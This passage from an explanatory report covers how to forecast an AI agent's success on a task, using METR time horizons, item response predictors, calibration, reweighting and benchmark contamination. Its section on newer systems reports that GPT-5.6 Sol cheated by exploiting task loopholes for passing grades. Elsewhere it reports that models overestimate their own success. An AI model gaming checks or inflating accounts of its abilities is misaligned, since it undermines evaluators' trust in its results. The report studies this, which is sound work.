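probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

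A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI system and clustered around 0.6, which means the failure rate declines as tasks get longer. The table compares the three curves for a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

| Task length | METR's curve | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
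| 1 hour | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 2 hours | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 8 hours | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 16 hours | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The constant-rate model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord doesn't think the difference is enough to decide which to use.

A failure rate can decline even if the agent does not become more reliable as it works through a task. If half of all tasks were impossible for the agent and it never failed on the others, its success rate would be 50% at every task length. A mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens the curve in this way, and the GPT-5 results show that such a mixture exists.

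The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would be about 4 minutes with a constant failure rate but 7 seconds with METR's curve. Ord reports that when both curves are fitted to the data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's, and concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain. METR says that measuring these horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks faulty.

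### The slope and the flat stretch

METR's own curve predicts almost certain success on short, very easy tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

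METR then compared several curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. The best was its usual curve with one slope shared by all systems. There are evidently too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each system reliably.

Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but estimated from the data how difficulty changes with length. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Their curves had better average scores than the shared-slope version on all 12 measures for held-out tasks. Most of the improvement came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two versions give nearly the same curves for the strongest systems. For an older or weaker system, learning that a task takes 20 minutes instead of 5 should therefore barely change the manager's credence.

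### Tasks of equal length

Some of the variation among tasks of equal length has recognisable causes. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In failed runs, they seemed to struggle where they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, so the manager should expect a lower probability of success than the curve gives if her task begins with a vague request.

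The kind of work can matter even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where the data were less robust. Horizons were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. If that ratio and the same slope held for Opus 4.5, its horizon for visual computer use would be 3 to 7 minutes, and its chance of success on a two-hour task would be 0.10 to 0.16 instead of 0.63.

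In some collections of tasks, length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success and the price of the freelance programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark, although price should roughly reflect the hours needed. In METR's January post, the author writes that he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian also cite weak relationships between human time and AI success in video understanding and in a broad set of economically relevant tasks.

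Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, used an item response model to estimate each task's difficulty from AI systems' results alone, then compared it with human time. On METR's original 170 tasks, difficulty accounted for 81% of the variance in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much time. This relationship is strong, but the tasks range from seconds to many hours, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. The result is weaker evidence that length predicts difficulty among tasks of similar length, such as a two-hour task and a three-hour one.

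The same conversion predicted human times for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, after the researchers removed those no model had solved. The predictions accounted for 45% of the variance in the recorded times, and 92.3% of them were within a factor of two of those times. For a task no system has tried, the manager might instead ask a language model how long it would take a person. When Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both models ranked the Cybench challenges sensibly but consistently overestimated the times.

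### Newer systems and the longest tasks

METR's March 2026 note gives enough detail to repeat the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon of any system at the time. The horizons in the table are either stated in the note or implied by its figures.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Two-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 0.74 | 0.56 |
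| One slope for all systems | 8 hours 20 minutes | 96 minutes | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Usual curve, without public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The 50% horizon varies by 40%, but the probability of success on either task varies by less than 10 percentage points, so the probability is the more stable result for someone with a particular task. The drop in the last row comes almost entirely from five public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

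Estimates for longer tasks are less reliable. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. The lengths of the longest tasks are also likely to be overestimated, because the highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high. METR calculated that correcting for noise could reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

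In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The next month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not produce an estimate it trusted. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating (breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole to get a passing grade) than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. R&D World reported that the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

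| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

With the slope of Opus 4.6's usual curve, the first and last of these horizons would give success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.89 on an eight-hour task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating attempts discards data from some of the most informative tasks. Leaving them out would also make the system look better than it is if it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution.

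METR's usual rule, which counts attempts that exploit a loophole as failures, best suits a manager who wants the work done properly. The resulting estimate may still be too low for a task without loopholes, because the system might have solved some of the tested tasks properly if it had found no loophole to exploit. Counting those attempts as successes instead predicts how often the system would pass an automatic test that it can exploit.

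## Prediction experiments: forecasting success on tasks held back

To test forecasts for tasks that a system has not attempted, researchers hide some existing results. They fit a predictor to the remaining results, forecast the hidden ones, and compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of the pass-rate baseline. They often divide the tasks into five parts and hide the results for each part in turn, so that every task gets a forecast from a predictor fitted without that task's results.

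Holding back random tasks tests how well a predictor works on new tasks from the same source. Predicting success on a whole benchmark that was held back is harder, and closer to what a manager faces when their own tasks come from somewhere else.

### From a task's description to its difficulty

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, ran experiments of both kinds on four coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, an agent has to fix reported problems in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, it works at the command line. In GSO, it has to make a program faster, and it succeeds only if the program reaches at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version.

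Their predictor for new tasks works in three steps:

1. Fit the simplest item response model to the visible results, which gives each agent an ability and each visible task a difficulty.
2. Describe every task, visible or hidden, by a list of numbers called features.
3. Learn from the visible tasks how features relate to difficulty, and use this to predict the difficulty of the hidden ones. An agent's ability minus the predicted difficulty is the log-odds of success.

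Some of the features are ratings by language models. Claude Opus 4.6 read each task and rated it on fixed scales. One scale runs from 1, for a fix that needs only basic Python, to 5, for one that needs obscure or highly specialised knowledge. Others cover how precisely the task describes the error, how much debugging it seems to need and how complex the correct solution is. GPT-5.4 explored the code and rated, for example, how widely a fix would be spread across it. The standard predictor uses 15 ratings.

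The other features come from an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text inside a language model. To produce it, Ge and colleagues gave an open model the task, its correct solution and a question about how difficult the task would be for a coding agent, then recorded the model's internal state at the end of the text.

The third step uses ridge regression. If f₁, f₂ and so on are a task's features, the predicted difficulty is

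b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

and the regression chooses b and the weights w to minimise

(sum of squared errors on the visible tasks) + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the regression could match every visible difficulty by fitting coincidences, because an embedding can contain more numbers than there are visible tasks. The researchers chose λ by hiding parts of the visible data and forecasting them in the same way.

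The table gives the AUC on hidden tasks from familiar benchmarks. The last column comes from an item response model fitted to all the results, including the hidden ones, so it shows roughly the most that a predictor of this type could achieve and is not a forecast.

| Benchmark | Each agent's pass rate | Best predictor from features | Model that has seen all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
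| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |

The features close a little over half of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit on SWE-bench Verified, and 30–40% of it on the other three benchmarks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 15 ratings by hand for their usefulness on these same benchmarks, though with a different random split of the tasks.

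### Why a constant forecast can score above 0.5

The baseline in the table gives each agent a single forecast for all tasks. Its AUC is still well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing because the calculation pools attempts from many agents, some much stronger than others.

Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks, and one solves 80% of them and the other 20%. A forecaster assigns a success probability of 0.8 to every attempt by the stronger agent and 0.2 to every attempt by the weaker one. If we pick a success and a failure at random, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance that the success came from the stronger agent and the failure from the weaker one, and the forecaster ranks these correctly. There is a 0.32 chance that both came from the same agent, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the forecaster doesn't distinguish between tasks.

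The manager has only one agent, so the baseline's AUC for her is exactly 0.5. The improvement from 0.718 to 0.841 comes from telling tasks apart, since the baseline already uses the agents' pass rates. But neither number is the AUC she should expect for her own agent, because with 50 agents, only about 2% of the pairs compare two attempts by the same agent.

### What the manager can see beforehand

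Ge and colleagues designed their predictor mainly for people who build benchmarks. They have the tests and the correct solution for each task, even if no agent has tried it. A manager who had the correct solution would not need the agent. To see what each kind of information contributes, the researchers added one at a time, using only ratings as features. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

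| Information behind the ratings | AUC |
|---|---|
| Problem statement | 0.786 |
| Also the state of the code | 0.797 |
| Also the tests | 0.833 |
| Also the correct solution | 0.845 |

The problem statement and the code alone give about 60% of the full improvement over the baseline. On GSO, however, they give an AUC of 0.713, no better than the 0.718 from pass rates alone. Adding the correct solution makes the largest difference on GSO, raising the AUC from 0.728 to 0.774. This suggests that the difficulty of speeding up a program is hard to judge from the request. If the manager's new task is a performance fix, she may do better to use the agent's record on such tasks than to rate the request.

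The tests also matter, probably because they define success. The researchers note that tests in coding benchmarks often check properties the problem statement never mentions. A colleague who reviews the agent's work may also have unwritten requirements, which won't be reflected in any rating of the request.

Another experiment used results from other agents on the same task. It held back all the results of some agents whose language model and scaffold each appeared in other agents, but never together. On SWE-bench Verified, predicting from the share of other agents that had solved each task gave an AUC of 0.852. Adding estimates of the model's and the scaffold's abilities raised this to 0.930, close to the upper limit of 0.949. This experiment and the earlier one held back different results, so they can be compared only roughly, but other agents' attempts seem to be better evidence than any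 description of a task.

The same method helps a firm that combines a known model with a known scaffold for the first time. Before the new agent attempted any tasks, the estimate of its ability was off by 0.79 on average. An error of that size would turn a true probability of 0.60 into a forecast of 0.77 or 0.40. Evaluators who started without the estimate had to test the agent on about ten random tasks to do as well. After about 40 tasks, starting with the estimate no longer gave an advantage.

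In these calculations, the agent's ability is the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. Using this sum instead of a separate ability for every combination of model and scaffold reduced the AUC by at most 0.005. Both versions give each combination a single ability, so neither allows a scaffold to help with some tasks and hinder others. The result therefore does not contradict the evidence from Hardy and colleagues that changing the scaffold alters which tasks an agent solves.

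When an attempt costs little and the manager can check the result automatically, she learns more by running the agent than by predicting what it will do. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350–500 for an average run of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, so one attempt costs a dollar or less on average. Forecasts are more useful when attempts are expensive, when a failure does damage, or when someone has to spend an hour checking whether the attempt succeeded.

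### A benchmark the predictor has never seen

When Ge and colleagues hid an entire benchmark and trained on the other three, the forecasts became much less accurate.

| Hidden benchmark | Model's pass rate elsewhere | Embeddings | Ratings | Both | Model that has seen all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| GSO | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

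The ratings still clearly beat the baseline, with a 95% interval for the improvement of 0.10 to 0.15 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.04 to 0.17 on GSO. Adding embeddings to the ratings made the forecasts worse here, although it had improved them on hidden SWE-bench Pro tasks when other tasks from that benchmark were used in training. Embeddings presumably capture details of wording and subject that correlate with difficulty in one benchmark but not in another. The researchers describe predictions for a new benchmark as a coarse first estimate.

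The AUC also doesn't show whether the forecasts for a new benchmark are too high overall. If every predicted difficulty is too low by 1.4, the AUC stays the same, but an agent with a forecast of 0.60 has a 0.27 chance of success. Ge and colleagues judge their predictors by AUC, so their results support using the predictor to decide which of two new tasks an agent is more likely to complete. They give much less support for treating a forecast of 0.60 as a 0.60 chance of success.

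An error that affects all tasks equally is easy to find with a few results. If the manager runs the agent on 30 of her own tasks, the observed success rate will have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish an average of 60% from one of 27%. She can then lower all the predicted log-odds by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of tasks unchanged.

### Rating the demands of a question

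Ge and colleagues give each task one difficulty, shared by every agent. Two agents of equal ability therefore get the same forecast for each task, even if one is good at mathematics and the other at languages. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rate what each question demands on 18 scales and call the set of rated questions ADeLe. They then learn, separately for each language model, how those demands affect its success.

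Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The remaining two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how much it asks for). A question that asks for ten simple additions has a high volume but needs no more mathematical ability than one addition. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. To make the levels comparable between scales, the researchers aimed for roughly one person in ten to be able to answer a level 2 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

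GPT-4o rated the questions. For each scale, it received the question, a description of every level and three example questions per level, and reasoned step by step before choosing a number. Five of the researchers also rated samples of 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers' final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

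Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on the full set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To estimate a model's ability on one demand scale, they calculate its success rate at each level of that scale. They count a question at level 3 for natural science, for example, only if none of its other demands is above 3, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. They take the area under the curve as the model's ability, which is normally close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

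Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate correctly. If the set had contained many more copies of the level-5 questions, this percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3. A model's profile of 18 abilities helps explain why its pass rates differ between benchmarks. For example, one of DeepSeek's smaller models has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. On two benchmarks meant to test mathematical reasoning, it solved 90.5% of GSM8K, where a typical question demands at most 2 on those scales, and 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

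### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues make their forecasts with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a question, such as whether its demand for logical reasoning is above 3, and then forecasts the success rate among similar questions in the training data. The inputs are the 18 demands and a separate rating, unguessability, of how hard it is to guess the answer. Each language model has its own forest, trained only on its own results. Within one model, the pass-rate baseline gives every question the same forecast, so its AUC is 0.5. These single-model results are closer to what the manager wants to know about her one agent.

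The researchers also measured calibration. They sorted the forecasts into ten bands of equal width, compared the average forecast in each band with the share of questions answered correctly, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more questions. The table shows the AUC with this calibration error in brackets, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. The lower two rows come from the paper's supplement, where Zhou and colleagues repeat the experiment with fewer inputs.

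| Inputs to the predictor | Random questions hidden | Whole types of task hidden | Whole benchmarks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (2) | 0.75 (4) |
| The six most useful | 0.81 (1.2) | 0.78 (3.1) | 0.74 (5.6) |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 (0.6) | 0.70 (4.5) | 0.64 (8.9) |

The predictor with three inputs had the smallest calibration error on random questions and the largest on new benchmarks. Good calibration on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a predictor will be well calibrated elsewhere.

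Zhou and colleagues mainly compared the ratings with a language model of 8 billion parameters that they trained to predict success directly from a question's text. On random hidden questions, the model's AUC was also about 0.84, but its calibration error was 4 points, compared with 1 for the ratings. Its AUC fell to 0.79 when they hid whole types of task, and when they hid whole benchmarks it fell much more than the ratings' AUC did. Embeddings of coding tasks showed the same pattern. A predictor that uses the text learns clues specific to the benchmarks it was trained on, so it loses more of its predictive power on tasks from a new source than ratings on fixed scales do.

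The last row of the table is a reason to expect less from such results in practice. A fair amount of the success in predicting these models comes from whether a question is multiple-choice, how long it is and how likely the model is to have seen something similar in training. If the manager's tasks are all private and open-ended, these features will vary less among them and help her less. The predictor still works without these three inputs, with an AUC of 0.83 on random questions, 0.80 on new types of task and 0.73 on new benchmarks.

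Zhou and colleagues claim that an average score of 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark allows no informed estimate of success on a single question from it. That seems too strong. Direct inference supports a credence of 0.80 for success on a question picked at random from the benchmark, and they acknowledge that average accuracy is well calibrated on familiar questions.

The experiment has limits that matter for agents. All the tasks are text questions with objective answers. The researchers removed questions of doubtful quality, and about another 12% because two automatic graders disagreed on GPT-4o's answer. Graders would disagree on many tasks in real work. GPT-4o was also the model whose success was easiest to predict, with an AUC of 0.88, perhaps partly because it served as the rater and was used to select questions. The strongest model tested was a December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1.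 Few questions were hard enough to challenge it, so the ratings would need higher levels and harder questions before anyone could rely on them for current systems.

### How many tasks to hand over

A manager who can keep some tasks back may care less about the AUC than about how much work she can safely hand over. PredictaBoard (Pacchiardi et al., 2025) measures this by pairing a language model with a predictor, setting a limit on the error rate, and finding how many tasks the user must reject to keep the error rate on accepted tasks below that limit.

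The calibration plots in Zhou and colleagues' supplement show how many of the 16,108 questions received a forecast in each band, which is enough for a similar calculation. If the forecasts are well calibrated and spread evenly within a band, the models should answer about 95% of the questions in the top band correctly.

| Model | Pass rate | Questions with a forecast above 0.8 | Questions with a forecast above 0.9 |
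|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 57% | 35% |
| o1 | 84% | 76% | 55% |

With the pass-rate baseline, a user has to accept all of the questions or none, so someone who tolerates 5% errors could give GPT-4o none. With the ratings, the same person could give it about a third. The forecasts also improve the expected Brier score for GPT-4o from 0.20 to about 0.13. But a predictor can't make up for a weak system. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers 40% of the questions correctly, and almost none of them can be recognised in advance as safe.

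The choice of predictor affects the error rate the user gets. The model trained on question text gave half of the questions a forecast above 0.9 for GPT-4o. Some of those forecasts were probably too high, because the model ranked questions about equally well on average but was less well calibrated. A user who trusted them would see more errors than intended. Forecasts based on the ratings could also be too high on new benchmarks. If they were 4 points too high, an intended error rate of 5% would become 9%.

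The top band can be well calibrated overall and still have a high error rate in one group of tasks, as the discussion of multicalibration showed. A manager who delegates mostly one kind of work should therefore check the error rate for that kind separately.

### Asking the system

The manager could also ask the agent for its own forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on the 1,140 programming tasks of BigCodeBench. Every model overestimated its success, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

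A record of earlier forecasts can correct the overestimation. Suppose the manager's agent forecasts a 0.95 chance of success on half of its tasks and 0.80 on the others, and solves 75% of the first half and 45% of the second. Its forecasts have a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.24 she would get by giving every task 0.6. If she replaces 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.80 with 0.45, the score improves to 0.22. The corrected forecasts score better than a constant 0.6 because the agent's original forecasts, though much too high, separated easier tasks from harder ones.

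She would have to repeat the correction for a new model or a different mix of tasks. Asking again halfway through a task doesn't reliably improve the forecast either, because several models in that study became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Asking an agent how good it is at a whole type of task, such as performance fixes, is even less useful. The answer would give every performance fix the same forecast, and the benchmark results already contain the agent's actual success rate on them.

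Another approach examines the system's internal state instead of its output. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers inside a network. As in the ridge regression on embeddings, the weights are chosen to best predict past successes. Probes applied to a model's state before it began to answer predicted its success on mathematics and coding problems better than simple features such as question length. The embeddings that Ge and colleagues used come from a model other than the agent, so they can describe a task but not what the agent has learned, which a probe might also detect. But probing requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

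Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which a language model's own uncertainty estimates were no better than those of an external predictor. In their supplement, they also distinguish forecasts made before the model answers from the more common test of whether a model can tell if a finished answer is right or wrong. That test can help the manager decide which results to check, but it comes too late to help decide whether to hand over the task.

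### People's forecasts

In many firms nobody trains a predictor, and the person with the task judges whether the system can do it. To study this judgement, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people change their expectations about a model's answer to one question after seeing whether it answered another correctly. The questions covered 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes didn't always follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions that people chose to give them.

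An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of a manager's tasks look easy to her, and she hands over only those.

| System | Tasks that look easy | Tasks that look hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Stronger | 65% | 95% | 80% |

The stronger system has the higher pass rate, but it would fail on 35% of the work she gives it, compared with 10% for the weaker one. She wrongly assumes that what looks easy to a person is easy for the system. The models in that study were from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different today. The GPQA writers' difficulty labels were of little use for the models, which suggests a similar problem.

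People still know things that the other sources lack. The manager may know that the colleague who reviews the work rejects any change to a certain file, or that the request leaves out an important condition. A rating model given only the request can't take this into account, and neither can the agent. But the manager has seen far fewer attempts than the thousands used to train a predictor, and may remember the surprising ones best.

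She can use both. If she rates each task from 1 to 5 before handing it over, she can add her rating to the regression as another feature. After enough tasks, the regression can estimate how much weight to give the rating, and that weight will be close to zero if her ratings don't predict which attempts succeed.

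## Controlled re-tests: changing the questions, the set-up or the mix of tasks

A regression fitted to the agent's past attempts, with or without the manager's ratings, still relies on future tasks and conditions resembling the past ones. Researchers test this assumption by changing one thing, such as the questions or the scaffold, and rerunning the same systems.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for a benchmark score to estimate performance on new tasks. The tested tasks must be independent of the system, so developers must not have trained it on them. They must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new tasks, and there must be enough of them. The table lists the main ways tested tasks can fail to represent tasks in use.

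| Difference | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Another mix of tasks | More long tasks in use | Reweight the existing results |
| Kinds of task that nobody tested | Vague requests | Test some of them |
| Exposure during training | Solutions on public websites | Test on new or private tasks |
| Defective tasks | Tests that reject correct solutions | Audit the tasks and repair or remove some |
| Another set-up | A different scaffold | Run the system again in the set-up used |

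Only the first of these needs no new work beyond a calculation.

### When only the mix differs

Of the 500 tasks in the example, 80% are short and 20% are long. Suppose that 30% of the manager's own tasks are short and 70% are long. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the mix changes but the success rate for each kind of task stays the same. The expected success rate in use is then

u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + …

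where each u is a group's share of the tasks in use and each s is the success rate on that group's tested tasks. For the manager this gives

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.35,

so she should expect 35% instead of 60%. This figure is for planning a year's work, or for a task she hasn't read yet. Once she knows that a task is long, the mix no longer matters, and her credence should be about 0.2.

The reweighted figure is less precise than the original because it depends mostly on the 100 long tasks, each of which now counts 3.5 times as much as in the plain average. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

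One of the formula's two conditions is that success rates within each group are the same in use as in the benchmark. Suppose all of the manager's short tasks are performance fixes, and that the agent solved 14 of the 35 short performance fixes in the benchmark, as in an earlier case. Her success rate on short tasks would then be 40% instead of 70%, and her overall rate 26% instead of 35%. She can correct this error by using narrower groups if someone recorded the kind of each task. But if her rates are lower because her requests are vague, narrower groups won't help, since none of the 500 tasks had a vague request.

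The benchmark must also include every group of tasks found in use. Suppose a fifth of the manager's tasks are in a programming language that the benchmark leaves out, and the rest have the mix above. The tested kinds contribute 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 to the overall rate. The untested fifth could contribute anything from 0 to 0.20, so the overall rate lies between 28% and 48%. This range is as wide as the untested share, and testing more tasks of the kinds already covered can't narrow it.

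Real benchmarks have large gaps of this sort. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the mix of 500 coding tasks in that benchmark. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and nearly half come from one, the web framework Django. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and refactorings, which reorganise working code, only 4%. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated that only three tasks would take more than four hours.

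A firm whose tasks mostly take one to four hours could reweight these results, but its estimate would depend on about 40 tasks and have a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. The results include almost no day-long tasks or work on private Java programs, so a firm with those tasks would have very little data to reweight.

A different mix can also change which system is better. Suppose a second agent solves 60% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. It scores 56% on the benchmark, below the first agent's 60%, but with the manager's mix it would solve 46% of tasks, compared with 35% for the first agent.

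Something similar happened with GDPx, a test of long work tasks in 11 fields that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, Astra comes first. Every model scored zero in law, so a law firm that relied on the overall 12% would badly overestimate its chance of success.

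### New questions from the same recipe

Reweighting corrects for recorded differences. To find out whether unrecorded differences matter, researchers can build a second benchmark the same way as the first.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on ImageNetV2, a new set of images made by repeating the process that had produced the test images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The ranking of the models barely changed, and a gain in accuracy on the old images came with a slightly larger gain on the new ones. This pattern is hard to explain by models having adapted to the old test set, because that should have affected some models much more than others. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

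Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a reason for the lower scores on the new images, which they reported in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The replicators had matched the difficulty of old and new images using the share of crowd workers who agreed that an image showed the labelled object. With only a few workers per image, this share is noisy, so they accepted some new images that were less clear than the old ones. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Even carefully repeating the method used to build a test can therefore produce harder tasks, and a lower score on new questions doesn't by itself show that a system memorised the old ones.

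Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and checked that people solved both sets at similar rates. Some families of models lost up to 8% in accuracy, while the strongest models of the time lost very little. If the new problems were simply harder, the losses would not be so uneven. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that those problems were in their training data.

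### Public and private tasks

Evaluators increasingly hold back some tasks to avoid contamination. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, the organisers report the best scores only on private or semi-private task sets. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many tests into one index, gave held-out tasks more weight in September, saying it wanted to prevent gaming.

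A gap between public and private scores can be hard to interpret. In the official set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The model may have had some exposure to the public games, or those games may be easier. Comparing tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff has the same problem. Brand and Denain mention a related coding benchmark where a model did better on the newer tasks, but the sample was small and those tasks may have been easier.

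*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 original reasoning problems, has a design that can separate the two explanations. The researchers kept all 820 problems private until they had tested the first set of models, then published 615 and held back 205. None of those first models can have trained on any of the problems, so their results show how the two parts differ in difficulty.

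Suppose these models score 3 points higher on the public part than on the private part, and a later model scores 70% on the public part and 58% on the private part. Difficulty explains about 3 points of the later model's 12-point gap, and exposure most likely explains the other 9. The manager's credence for a new problem of this kind should then start near the private score of 58%, or a few points higher if the problem resembles the public ones.

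A drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for errors. OpenAI's audits of two public coding benchmarks show how many errors such checks can reveal.

### Remembered solutions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported evidence of contamination in the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the correct solution and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. Another model checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much, and people reviewed the clearest cases.

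For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. In one case, Gemini produced details of both, including line numbers, from only the task's identifier.

The probe establishes exposure but doesn't measure how many extra tasks each model solved because of it. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure is therefore plausible, but the probe doesn't establish it. In the example, if 40 of the agent's 300 successes depended on remembered solutions, its success rate on comparable new tasks would be 52%. If the agent had seen the same solutions but could have solved those 40 tasks without them, the rate would still be 60%.

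OpenAI did find tasks on which GPT-5.2's success probably depended on memory. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the problem statement doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and so added it.

### Changed numbers and wording

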